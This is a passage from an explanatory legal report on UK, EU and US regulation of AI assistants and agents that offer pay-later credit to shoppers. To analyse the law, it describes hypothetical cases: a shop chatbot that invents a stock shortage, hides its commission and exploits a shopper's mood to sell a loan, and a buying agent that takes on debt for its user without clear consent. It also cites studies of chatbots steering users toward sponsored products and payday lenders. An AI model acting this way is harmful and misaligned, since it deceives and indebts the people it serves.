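The exemption covers only deferred payment credit (DPC), so a platform that introduces people to credit cards or interest-bearing loans needs authorisation. Platforms that qualify for the exemption must still follow the rules on financial promotions.

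| What the assistant does | Does the company running it need authorisation? | Who is responsible for the promotion? |
|---|---|---|
| A lender's chatbot offers the lender's own DPC | Yes, as a lender | The lender |
| A shop's assistant offers another company's DPC | No | An authorised firm, normally the lender, must approve it |
| A general assistant introduces users to a DPC lender | No, on the wording of the order | An authorised firm must approve it |
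| A general assistant introduces users to a credit card or an interest-bearing loan | Yes, as a credit broker | The platform, once authorised |

One conversation can easily cross these lines. Suppose a shopper asks whether they can split the cost of a £600 bicycle, and the assistant mentions three interest-free payments of £200 and a two-year plan with interest. It needs a licence to introduce the shopper to the second plan but not the first. Lenders often offer both, so a platform that wants to remain unlicensed has to make sure that its model never introduces shoppers to the second kind.

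### Approving words that a model hasn't written yet

An unauthorised business needs an authorised firm to approve its financial promotions, unless an exemption applies. Breaking this rule is a criminal offence. The rule applies to shops that promote another company's deferred payment credit, as Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT confirms final position on regulation of BNPL* (2025) explains. The lender will normally give this approval, if it has permission to do so, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK consumer credit reform and buy-now pay-later regulation* (2025).

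Some communications that only introduce people to an authorised firm don't normally need approval, but the same order that freed DPC brokers from licensing removed that exemption for DPC. Another exemption covers businesses that only carry other people's messages, such as telephone companies, but a platform whose model writes the messages itself is unlikely to qualify.

A reply like "Shall I set it up?" is clearly a promotion. "This shop accepts Klarna" is less clear. It may be just a fact, but it starts to look like an inducement if the assistant brings up Klarna unprompted after the user has said they can't afford a pair of boots.

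A lender can easily approve a banner by having someone read it and sign it off, but approving a chatbot's replies is much harder. Suppose a shop's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and writes five replies about payment in each. If an employee spent 30 seconds checking each reply, this would take about 417 hours a day, or the work of about 52 full-time employees, and shoppers would have to wait for their answers.

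A company could avoid the problem by letting the model discuss boots but not credit. When a shopper asks about paying later, the software would show a fixed panel approved by the lender, much like the interactive panel that Block wants for its repayment schedules. This is the safest approach, but the model could not answer even reasonable questions about credit, such as whether returning the boots cancels the loan. The lender could also approve fixed answers to the most common questions.

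More ambitiously, the lender could approve the whole system, including its instructions, its test results and a second model that blocks unsuitable replies. That might produce better conversations, but it stretches the idea of approving a promotion's content, since nobody has seen the content at the time of approval. Neither PS26/1 nor the Treasury's order addresses this. The lender would be taking a legal risk on every sentence the system wrote.

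An authorised firm doesn't need anyone else to approve its promotions, so this difficulty doesn't arise for a lender's own chatbot. The promotions still have to be clear, fair and not misleading. A large platform could also become authorised to avoid needing approval, but it would then be subject to the Consumer Duty for its regulated activities.

### Consumer law and the CMA's fines

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* covers any business that deals with consumers, whether or not it is authorised. It prohibits misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling where these are likely to change what an average consumer decides. It also bans some practices outright, including falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time. An AI platform can break these rules even when it promotes another company's product.

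The manipulative reply about the boots could therefore be unlawful whoever runs the assistant. The claim about the woman's size is false or at best made up, and "most people split it these days" is misleading if most people don't. Leaving out the later payments and the commission could count as misleading omissions. The Act also covers an overall presentation that is likely to deceive even when each statement is true, so the company couldn't defend "only £40" just by pointing out that £40 was due today.

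The CMA can now find that a business has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its annual global turnover without going to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that these powers apply to the conduct of AI agents in the same way as to human conduct.

On 9 March 2026, the CMA published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. A business is responsible for its agent even if another company designed or supplied it (Taylor Wessing, 2026). It should consider labelling the agent if customers might mistake it for a person. According to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA expects businesses to train and test their agents properly, keep monitoring them and fix problems promptly. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a business that ignored it would be in a weak position if the CMA investigated.

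This is the strongest protection for someone using a general assistant, because it doesn't depend on a licence. It is weaker than the Consumer Duty in two ways. First, it prohibits unfair conduct but doesn't require the business to aim for a good outcome, so an honest chatbot can comply while selling a loan to someone who plainly shouldn't take it. Second, the CMA would have to show that the conduct was likely to affect the decision of an average consumer or an average member of a vulnerable group. This is simple to prove for a false claim about stock but harder for thousands of different conversations in which the assistant slightly favoured borrowing, although an experiment like that of Salvi and colleagues could measure the bias.

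### Does the FCA need new rules for AI?

The FCA believes its existing rules are enough. It relies on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for the parts of a firm they run. In July 2026 the FCA called this approach "critical" to keeping pace with a rapidly changing environment. The argument has some force, because a duty to avoid foreseeable harm covers both the chatbots of 2023 and agents that can make payments, whereas a rule written for those chatbots would not have covered the agents.

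However, the Senior Managers Regime, which is half of the FCA's approach to AI, doesn't yet apply to every DPC lender. Under PS26/1, a lender with only temporary permission is exempt until it has full authorisation, and a firm authorised for other business is exempt for its DPC lending while its permission for that lending is temporary. These exemptions probably cover only a few lenders, and not for long.

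The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, accuses the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see approach" and "not doing enough" to manage the risks of AI, as Sagar (2026) reports in *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks*. The committee found that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI, with insurers and international banks the heaviest users. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when it causes harm, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*.

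The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied in April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury agreed with the committee that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities for consumers and the wider economy, and acknowledged the risks. The FCA's July statement shows that the criticism did not change its basic approach.

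The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030, and the FCA published *The Mills Review* (2026) on 6 July. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, Mills found the existing framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) reports that research for the review suggested about a fifth of UK adults might be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set.

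Of Mills's seven recommendations, the most important for credit offers is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary between businesses that need authorisation and those that don't. The DPC broking exemption shows why. The Consumer Duty, however flexible the FCA makes it, can't help someone whose assistant belongs to a company outside that boundary. The Treasury sets the boundary by order, so the FCA can't redraw it. According to HSF Kramer, Mills also recommended monitoring the move to autonomous models and developing a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability.

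In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to stay unchanged, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI and a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026. Examples of good practice would help a lender design a chatbot, but they would not by themselves answer the committee's question about who is accountable, particularly when the chatbot belongs to someone else.

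The UK can supervise some technology companies directly under the Critical Third Parties Regime, which lets the FCA and the Bank of England investigate non-financial companies, including AI and cloud providers, whose services are critical to the financial sector. When the committee reported in January, more than a year after the regime began, the government had not designated any companies under it. Designation depends on how much financial firms rely on a company's services, so the provider of an assistant that sends millions of shoppers to lenders might never qualify.

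## What does EU law require of an AI agent that offers credit?

A lender that offers credit through an AI agent in the EU must explain the loan, disclose when the offer is personalised, get the borrower's clear agreement and check that the borrower can repay. Most of these duties come from a directive that began to apply on 20 November 2026. Other EU laws prohibit manipulating the borrower, but the threshold for a violation varies widely and is highest in the AI Act.

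### The credit directive and the states that are late

These duties come mainly from the second Consumer Credit Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). Because it is a directive, each of the EU's 27 governments has to write it into national law. They had until 20 November 2025 to pass those laws and another year to start applying them, according to Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*.

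Most governments missed the first deadline. According to CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, began proceedings against 23 of them in January 2026. By 1 October, 16 had still not notified the Commission of complete laws: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. According to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026), the Commission gave them two months to comply, after which it can take them to the EU's Court of Justice.

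Those two months have only just run out, and some of the sixteen may have finished transposing the directive since. A country can also be on the list despite having a law. Vixio records that France fully transposed the directive in September 2025, yet the Commission still counted it as late a year later. Ireland was further behind and had not published its law by May 2026, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody.

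The delay matters because a borrower generally can't enforce a directive against a private lender. Without a national law implementing the directive, a court can interpret existing rules in line with it only as far as their wording allows. A shopper in a country that is late to implement the directive may therefore have fewer rights than one in Austria, whose new consumer credit act took effect on 20 November. APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) reports that Austria's retail trade association welcomed the protection against over-indebtedness but warned of bureaucracy and less freedom in how people pay.

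### Which pay-later plans it covers

The previous directive, from 2008, left out loans under €200 and credit free of interest and charges, so most BNPL escaped it. The new one covers both, and recital 16 names BNPL specifically. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They don't bind anyone, but courts use them to interpret the articles.)

A shop that gives its own customers time to pay stays outside the directive if no third party provides the credit, the customer pays nothing extra apart from limited late fees, and the last payment falls within 50 days of delivery. For large online shops, the limit is 14 days. The European Parliament and Council justify the stricter limit on the grounds that these shops can drive people towards impulsive buying.

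A small shop can therefore run its own six-week pay-in-four plan without following the directive, but a large online shop can't. Three monthly payments take about 60 days, which is normally too long for either to be exempt. The UK regime doesn't cover shops' own interest-free instalment plans at all.

The duties fall on lenders and credit intermediaries. A credit intermediary is a business that, for payment, presents or offers credit agreements, helps prepare them, or concludes them on a lender's behalf. The European Parliament and Council exclude a business that is "merely introducing" a consumer to a lender. A company is probably a credit intermediary if its assistant shows a plan's terms and helps the user apply, and the company earns something from the loan. It probably isn't one if the assistant only links to the lender's site.

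### Advertising, explanations and personalised offers

Suppose the woman who needs work boots lives in Vienna. The boots cost €120, and she can pay €40 today and €40 in each of the next two months, with no interest.

Any advertising for the plan must carry the warning "Caution! Borrowing money costs money" or an equivalent. Governments can't waive this for interest-free loans, so the warning will appear even on plans that cost nothing if the borrower pays on time. Although it fits those plans poorly, it puts the word "borrowing" in the offer, which UK rules don't require.

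An advertisement that mentions an interest rate or any cost of the credit must also give standard information, including the amount of credit and the annual percentage rate. But for loans under €200 and interest-free loans, governments may waive the requirement to state the duration of the loan, the cash price and deposit, and the total payable and size of the instalments. Those figures would show the shopper what "only €40!" leaves out. A voice assistant may be able to omit most of them too, because the directive relaxes the rule where the medium can't display information.

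The directive doesn't define advertising, so an answer to "can I split this?" may not count as an advertisement, though a banner clearly does. Article 7 largely avoids this problem by also covering "marketing communications", which must be fair, clear and not misleading. It bans wording that may create false expectations about the cost of credit or the total payable, which could well include "Only €40!"

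Article 8 also bans advertising that encourages people to borrow by suggesting that credit would improve their financial situation. This could apply even to the honest sales reply in the boots example, that paying in instalments "leaves you money for the week". A court might well decide that the remark was about timing and didn't promise to make the shopper better off, but a cautious lender would probably stop its model from saying it. Governments may also ban advertising that highlights how easy or fast the credit is, which would make "Shall I set it up?" risky too.

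The shopper must receive a standard form before she agrees. Its first part shows the price of the boots, the amount of credit, every payment and the cost of paying late. She should get it in good time, but the directive still allows a loan that takes two minutes to arrange. If she had the form for less than a day before agreeing, then between one and seven days after the agreement she must get a reminder that she can withdraw.

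She can withdraw from the loan within 14 days without giving a reason, but she must then repay the €80 within 30 days, and she might not have borrowed it if she had had €80 to spare. Returning the boots works better, because when a consumer uses an EU right to withdraw from a purchase, the loan linked to it ends too.

Article 12 requires the lender and, where applicable, the credit intermediary to explain the loan well enough for the borrower to judge whether it suits their needs and finances. The explanation must cover what happens if the borrower pays late. Recital 45 calls for a personalised explanation that takes account of how much the borrower knows about credit.

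Shops that arrange credit as a sideline don't have to supply the standard form themselves, because the lender must make sure the borrower gets it. Article 12 has no such exception for explaining the credit, so a shop's assistant that acts as a credit intermediary seems to be required to give the shopper an explanation. A language model could do this very well. If the shopper has mentioned when her rent is due, for example, it could point out that the second payment is due three days before the rent.

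Article 13 also requires lenders and intermediaries to tell consumers when an offer is personalised through automated processing of their data. The related recital is about personalised prices, but the article covers any "personalised offer". That should include a payment plan that an assistant suggests because the user has just mentioned a car repair.

The directive requires the notice to disclose only that the offer is personalised. "We have tailored this offer to you automatically" would probably be enough, although many people would take it as a compliment. The lender doesn't have to disclose why it made the offer, even if the reason was that the customer seemed short of money. Salvi and colleagues found that a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced a chatbot's persuasiveness, and there is little reason to expect this notice to work better.

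### When a suggestion counts as advice

An assistant that writes "I think this plan suits you" is making a personal recommendation. The directive requires a lender or intermediary that provides such advisory services to find out about the consumer's finances and aims, consider a sufficiently large number of the credit agreements it offers, recommend something suitable, act in the consumer's best interests, and give the consumer a record of the recommendation.

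A company can avoid these duties fairly easily. The directive defines advisory services as separate from granting or arranging credit, so a lender can argue that its chatbot's encouragement is ordinary selling. Lenders only have to tell consumers whether they are providing advice, and most would presumably have the chatbot say that they aren't. That claim is harder to defend if the chatbot then spends ten messages discussing the user's rent and recommending a plan.

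The directive also reserves advisory services for lenders and credit intermediaries, though governments may admit a few others, such as supervised advisers and non-profit debt counsellors. Payment is part of the definition of a credit intermediary but not of the definition of advice. Read literally, the directive could therefore, probably unintentionally, prohibit a general assistant that earns nothing from lenders from recommending a particular loan, while allowing one that takes commission and arranges the loan to recommend it.

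Article 16 also requires lenders and intermediaries to warn a consumer when a credit agreement may create a specific risk for them, given their financial situation. This duty appears to apply whether or not the company gives advice. If a customer types "I'm broke until Friday" to a lender's chatbot, the company has information suggesting such a risk, and offering credit without a warning would be difficult to justify.

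### Getting a clear yes

A buying agent may put its user into debt while following instructions. In the earlier example, the agent bought boots on a payment plan to stay within a monthly spending limit.

The directive bans granting credit without the consumer's "prior request and explicit agreement". Under Article 15, lenders and intermediaries also can't infer agreement from default options such as pre-ticked boxes. Agreement must be a clear affirmative act that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A monthly spending limit doesn't meet any of these requirements for agreeing to a loan.

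The lender may never see the instruction. It receives an application from software acting for the customer, which looks exactly like a clear yes. Neither article addresses whether an agent may give that yes for its user. It would be safest for the lender to ask the customer directly, for example through a confirmation screen in the lender's own app. This would rule out fully automatic borrowing, but customers could still let their agents do everything else.

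These rules govern the loan but don't stop companies from suggesting it. Recital 51 confirms that lenders and intermediaries may still advertise and offer credit at the point of sale, so an assistant can raise the subject with a shopper who never asked about it. If the shopper then agrees and applies, that will presumably count as a prior request, because otherwise the recital would allow offers that nobody could accept.

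### The creditworthiness assessment

Before every loan, the lender must make a thorough assessment of the borrower's creditworthiness "in the interest of the consumer". The assessment must use information about the borrower's income and expenses, in proportion to the size and risk of the loan. The lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations under the agreement.

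Dana, who repaid her phone on time by cutting her food budget, would be better protected under EU law than in the UK. Under Article 18, an assessment can't rest solely on credit history, so a lender couldn't approve her just because she had always paid before. It would have to look at her expenses, which would show that the payments don't fit her budget. But the final test is whether she is likely to meet her obligations, and she always has. Her protection would depend largely on whether a regulator gives more weight to that test or to the words "in the interest of the consumer".

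The same article requires credit intermediaries to accurately pass on to the lender the necessary information they obtain from the consumer. If a shop's assistant counts as a credit intermediary and a customer tells it that they have lost their job, the shop can't withhold this from the lender and let the application go through. A company that only introduces customers has no such duty, even if a customer tells its assistant the same thing.

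Lenders must leave some of what people tell an assistant out of the assessment. They must not use health data or information from social networks. They could consider that a customer's income has fallen because of sick leave, but not the diagnosis.

When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask the lender for human intervention, which means a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. This right is most useful to people wrongly refused credit, and someone whom a chatbot has just talked into a loan is unlikely to ask for a review of the approval.

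Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Companies may make such decisions when a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but the person can demand human intervention. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

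Guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities applies the same idea to marketing. One of its examples is a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, signs up and falls further into debt. An agent that repeatedly suggested such loans to a struggling user would fit that description well, but one that made a single offer of an interest-free plan would not.

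### A right to a human, except for most loans

A second directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), covers financial services that people buy online or by phone. It has applied since 19 June 2026. Governments had to pass laws implementing it by 19 December 2025, according to BTA's *EC opens infringement procedure against Bulgaria for failure to transpose EU* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package* (2026) reports that 21 of them received formal notices for missing that date.

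The directive gives consumers the right to talk to a person when a company explains a financial service through online tools. Recital 40 mentions chatbots. Consumers should always be able to reach a person before signing, free of charge and during business hours.

However, most of this directive does not apply when another EU law already covers the same subject for a particular financial service. The table shows how the articles apply to a loan that falls under the credit directive, based on the text from the Council of the EU (2023).

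| Rule in the distance-contracts directive | Does it apply to the loan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information before the contract (Article 16a) | No | The credit directive has its own rules and standard form |
| Right to withdraw (Article 16b) | No | The credit directive has its own right |
| Online withdrawal button (Article 11a) | Probably not | Recital 37 ties the button to the withdrawal rights that this directive's own framework grants |
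| Explanations and the right to a human (Article 16d) | Probably not | The credit directive has its own rules on explanations |
| Ban on dark patterns (Article 16e) | Yes | The article has no clause that gives way |

The fourth row is surprising. The right to a human is in the article on explanations, and recital 15 treats it as part of the same rule. Since the credit directive has its own article on explanations, only that article should apply, and it doesn't mention a human. A consumer group could argue that the credit directive leaves the matter open, so the right still applies. The Court of Justice hasn't settled this because the rule is too new.

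If borrowers lose the right to have a person explain a loan when the credit directive covers it, the result is perverse. Someone who borrows €150,000 online without security could insist on a human explanation, because loans above €100,000 are generally outside the directive, while someone who borrows €80 for boots would have to rely on the chatbot. Small loans carry less risk, but the people who take them often have less money and less experience of credit.

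The ban on dark patterns matters more for an AI agent. Companies that conclude financial contracts at a distance may not design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that deceives or manipulates consumers, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. "Interface" here means any software, including a chatbot. Recital 41 covers impairment "either on purpose or in effect", so there is no need to ask what a language model intended.

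Whether the ban applies to the model's words is less certain. Legislators were mostly thinking of buttons and pop-ups, and the recital refers to the "structure, design or functionalities" of an interface. But it also covers presenting choices in a non-neutral way by making some more prominent, whether through visual, auditory "or other components". The models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did this in prose when they praised sponsored books and described the others flatly. A company that instructs a model to do this is surely operating its interface in a non-neutral way.

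Under the article, each government must also address at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking for a decision the consumer has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. A chatbot that asks "Shall I set it up?" again after the shopper has said no is an example of the second. A country could legislate only on the third, though the general ban would still apply there.

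### When persuasion becomes an unfair commercial practice

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to nearly all selling to consumers, and the credit directive keeps it in place as a "safety net". The 2005 directive allows persuasion as such. A practice is unfair if it misleads consumers, puts improper pressure on them or falls short of professional diligence, and is also likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It can be unfair even if the company didn't intend this and the consumer lost no money.

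The threshold for breaching this directive is low when facts are false or hidden, and the invented shortage of boots and the concealed commission could both breach it, as they could UK law. The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes showing search results without disclosing paid placement. An assistant's answer to "find me a way to pay for this" serves much the same purpose as a search result, but nobody has established that it legally counts as one.

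Pressure is harder to prove. The directive bans "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A chatbot that used a customer's bereavement to sell a loan would be at serious risk of breaching the ban. "After the week you've had, you deserve something nice" is manipulative, but a bad week is probably not a serious enough misfortune to count.

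The average consumer in this test is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which tends to favour the company. *Compass Banca* (2024) concerned an Italian lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions, but held that offering the two products together was not always unfair. An authority would have to show that the particular presentation was likely to distort the consumer's decision.

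A regulator could investigate this with an experiment like Salvi and colleagues', comparing a lender's chatbot with a neutral version. In their experiment, the chatbot's persuasion changed the choice of roughly one reader in three. But the result of such a test wouldn't decide the case, because under the directive's recitals the average consumer test is not a statistical one. A court could accept that a third of customers had changed their minds and still conclude that the average consumer would not have.

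The directive also lets authorities judge a practice by its effect on the average member of a vulnerable group, if that group is clearly identifiable. It lists age, infirmity and credulity as sources of vulnerability, but not debt or poverty.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly without national laws. Article 5 has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the prohibitions could apply to selling credit. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

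Both require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, which sets them apart from the rest of EU law on persuasion.

| Rule | Conduct | Effect on the decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dark patterns | An interface that deceives, manipulates or otherwise impairs | Impairs a free and informed decision | Not required |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading, pressuring or careless selling | Likely to change the average consumer's decision | Not required |
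| AI Act, manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The person decides differently because of impaired judgement | Significant |
| AI Act, vulnerability | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Materially distorts the person's behaviour | Significant |

The manipulative reply about the boots deceives the shopper, exploits her mood, and may well change her decision. But the worst likely outcome is an €80 debt and one or two late fees. This is almost certainly not significant harm, so the AI Act wouldn't prohibit the reply, although the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive probably would.

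The Act's recitals include harm that accumulates over time. An assistant that talked one struggling customer into 23 loans in a year, the typical number for a heavy BNPL user in the US, would therefore be much closer to breaching the Act.

The Commission published non-binding guidelines on these prohibitions in February 2025. In one example, a company uses an algorithm to target advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial straits. The Commission considers this prohibited because it exploits their despair and causes them significant financial harm. Under the guidelines, a bank may still use a customer's age or economic situation as an input to its lending systems if it complies with other law and does so to protect and support vulnerable people.

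The phrase "specific social or economic situation" is narrower than it sounds. The recitals mention people living in extreme poverty. Under the guidelines, temporary circumstances such as unemployment or over-indebtedness may also count, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. An ordinary employee who is short of money until payday probably falls outside the rule.

In Wu and colleagues' test, most models recommended payday lenders to a user in serious financial trouble, which is much closer to the Commission's example. A company that deployed such a model in the EU would expose desperate people to expensive debt. Its best defence would be that a payday loan isn't always predatory or seriously harmful.

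Under the guidelines, the ban may apply even if nobody designed the manipulation, because a system may learn manipulative techniques from its data or during training. It could cover, for example, an AI shop assistant that learned from sales figures to sell more loans by hiding the full price. There would still have to be significant harm.

The guidelines also allow persuasion that is transparent and respects the person's autonomy, even if it appeals to emotions. The recitals also exempt common advertising practices that comply with other law. So the ban mostly covers conduct that was already illegal under consumer law, and adds larger fines when it causes serious harm.

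### Why credit scoring is high-risk and sales talk is not

The AI Act bans some AI practices outright and classes certain other systems as high-risk. Companies may use high-risk systems only with safeguards such as risk management, good-quality data, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include those intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect fraud.

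A sales chatbot isn't on the list. According to Recital 56 of the credit directive, scoring is included because it determines people's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity. Legislators were worried about software that unfairly refuses people. An assistant that encourages everyone to borrow widens access instead, and the Act has no matching category for software that makes credit too easy to accept.

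An agent that only describes a credit plan isn't high-risk. If it also asks about the user's income and works out whether they are likely to qualify, it is evaluating creditworthiness, and the company needs the high-risk safeguards for that part of the system. Many companies will avoid this requirement by having the agent pass the user's answers to the lender's software.

Emotion recognition is also on the high-risk list, but only when it relies on biometric data. The list would therefore cover a voice assistant that detects sadness in a customer's tone, but not a text assistant that infers it from a message such as "I've had a miserable week."

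The high-risk rules won't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its technology laws. The AI part of that package is already in force, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026). Until the high-risk rules apply, the credit directive and the GDPR provide the main protection against bad automated lending decisions.

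One AI Act duty has covered sales chatbots since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply systems meant to talk to people must design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This would have helped the customers in Luo and colleagues' 2019 experiment, but it does little for someone who has opened an AI assistant on purpose. The duty doesn't require companies to disclose who pays them or what they instructed the model to sell.

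### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission plans to address newer forms of online manipulation through the Digital Fairness Act. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reported on 11 November that new digital fairness rules would give consumers the same level of protection online as offline. The Act is still a proposal and has no legal force. The European Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text, which often takes more than a year, and companies would then normally get time to prepare.

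In its 2025 consultation on the Act, the Commission asked about dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, including the targeting of people's vulnerabilities. Rules on unfair personalisation could fill a gap, because existing law lets a company use what a customer has revealed about their money troubles to time an honest loan offer, provided it meets its duties to warn, explain and check. The effect on AI-mediated credit will depend largely on whether the final rules cover what an assistant writes as well as how its screens look, and whether they apply to financial services at all.

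## What protection does US federal law give?

US federal law does little to protect someone whom an AI agent persuades to take a pay-in-four loan. Most federal rules on disclosing the cost of credit don't apply to the lender, and it has no federal duty to check that the borrower can repay. The best protection is a general ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP), which could cover a manipulative chatbot. But the CFPB, the agency that mainly enforces the ban, has been cutting back its enforcement since 2025.

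### Why four payments and not five

The Truth in Lending Act makes lenders disclose the cost of credit in a standard way, so that borrowers can compare offers. Its general rules apply only if the credit carries a finance charge, such as interest, or if the borrower repays it under a written agreement in more than four instalments. Pay-in-four loans generally fall outside these rules because they have no interest and exactly four instalments. Late fees don't normally change this, because under Regulation Z, which implements the Act, a charge for an unexpected late payment isn't a finance charge.

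The four-instalment test exists because sellers could hide the cost of credit in the price and claim to charge nothing for it. The Supreme Court upheld the test in 1973 for that reason. The same concern applies to pay-in-four, since a shop that pays Sezzle 6.1% of each sale may recover some of that fee through higher prices. An interest-free plan would come under the Act if it had a fifth payment.

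The Act generally does cover the longer monthly loans that the same lenders offer. The lender must disclose the annual percentage rate (APR), the payment schedule and the total of the payments before the borrower is bound. An advertisement that mentions the size of a payment must also give the repayment terms and the APR, so a banner can't read "Only $28 a month!" without them.

Regulation Z's advertising rules might not apply to a chatbot's replies about credit. The regulation's official commentary excludes "direct personal contacts", such as cost estimates for one customer, from the definition of an advertisement. It is unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts as a personal contact when the same system writes similar replies to many other people.

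### The rule that treated pay-later accounts as credit cards

In May 2024, the CFPB tried to bring pay-in-four under part of the Act with the interpretive rule *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z); Use of Digital User Accounts* (2024). The Act's definition of a credit card includes any "other credit device" and already covered coupon books and bare account numbers. Because shoppers log in to a BNPL account repeatedly to get credit, the bureau concluded that the account was such a device and the lender a card issuer. Congress had also told the regulator to apply some credit card rules to card issuers whose credit has no finance charge and at most four instalments.

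From 30 July 2024 the bureau therefore expected pay-in-four lenders to disclose the cost of credit, send periodic statements, and handle disputes and refunds as card companies do. Someone who returned a pair of boots would have had a legal right to dispute the remaining payments. The bureau did not require these lenders to limit penalty fees or check whether borrowers could repay, because those rules cover only open-end card accounts, where the customer can keep borrowing and repaying on one credit line.

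The Financial Technology Association (2024), an industry group, objected that a BNPL account gives no access to an open-end credit line, and it later sued. The bureau had pointed out that BNPL apps show an "amount available to spend", much like a credit limit, but acknowledged that lenders typically don't guarantee that amount and assess each loan separately.

People also disagreed about whether borrowers needed the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, some in the industry argued that lenders already offered dispute procedures and cost disclosures, and one survey found that 99% of users understood their terms. Consumer groups replied that borrowers often had problems with these voluntary protections and no clear legal rights when that happened. Other research found that borrowers understood the terms less well than the survey suggested.

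The CFPB changed its position after the Trump administration took over. In March 2025 it told the court that it planned to revoke the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB plans to revoke BNPL interpretive rule* (2025). On 6 May it announced that it would not prioritise enforcing the rule and would concentrate on threats to groups such as service members and veterans, as Orrick's *CFPB states it will not enforce rule targeting Buy Now, Pay Later* (2025) reports. It withdrew the rule on 12 May.

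The CFPB has no plans to reissue its interpretive rule on buy now, pay later (BNPL) loans. Vixio's *CFPB Confirms It Has No Plans To Reissue BNPL Interpretive Rule* reports the bureau's view that the rule "inappropriately applied open-end credit regulations to closed-end BNPL loans", which burdened lenders and did little for consumers. The bureau is partly right, because periodic statements suit a balance that can run for years better than a loan that ends after six weeks. But that is a reason to write disclosure and refund rules for BNPL, and the bureau hasn't proposed any.

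Members of Congress have introduced several bills on buy now, pay later (BNPL) loans, but none, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, deals with how a seller or an AI system persuades people to borrow. Some, including H.R. 6891 and its Senate counterpart S. 3561, address whether the Truth in Lending Act applies to pay-in-four loans. Others would require studies of BNPL's effects on credit reporting or on members of the military, and one would limit the use of pay-in-four to buy semi-automatic rifles. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

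### No general duty to check ability to repay

Federal law requires lenders to consider the borrower's ability to repay for mortgages and credit cards, but not for consumer loans in general.

| Type of credit | Truth in Lending disclosures | Federal ability-to-repay check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-in-four | Generally none | None |
| Monthly loan with interest | Yes | None |
| Credit card | Yes | Yes, for the minimum payments |
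| Mortgage | Yes | Yes, for the loan's payments, with verified information |

The mortgage test is the stricter of the two. The lender must reasonably and in good faith conclude that the borrower can repay. It must verify income or assets using reliable records and consider the borrower's other debts.

A credit card company only has to consider whether the applicant can make the minimum payments, and it can generally rely on the income the applicant states. Suppose a card has a $5,000 limit and 24% interest, and the minimum payment is the month's interest plus 1% of the balance. Someone who has used the whole limit must pay $150 a month, made up of $100 in interest and $50 off the debt. An applicant who can pay that $150 can pass the test. The company applies the test when it opens the account or raises the limit, not when an AI agent later uses the card to buy something.

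The CFPB wrote a similar duty for payday loans and some other expensive credit in 2017 but revoked it in 2020, before lenders had to comply.

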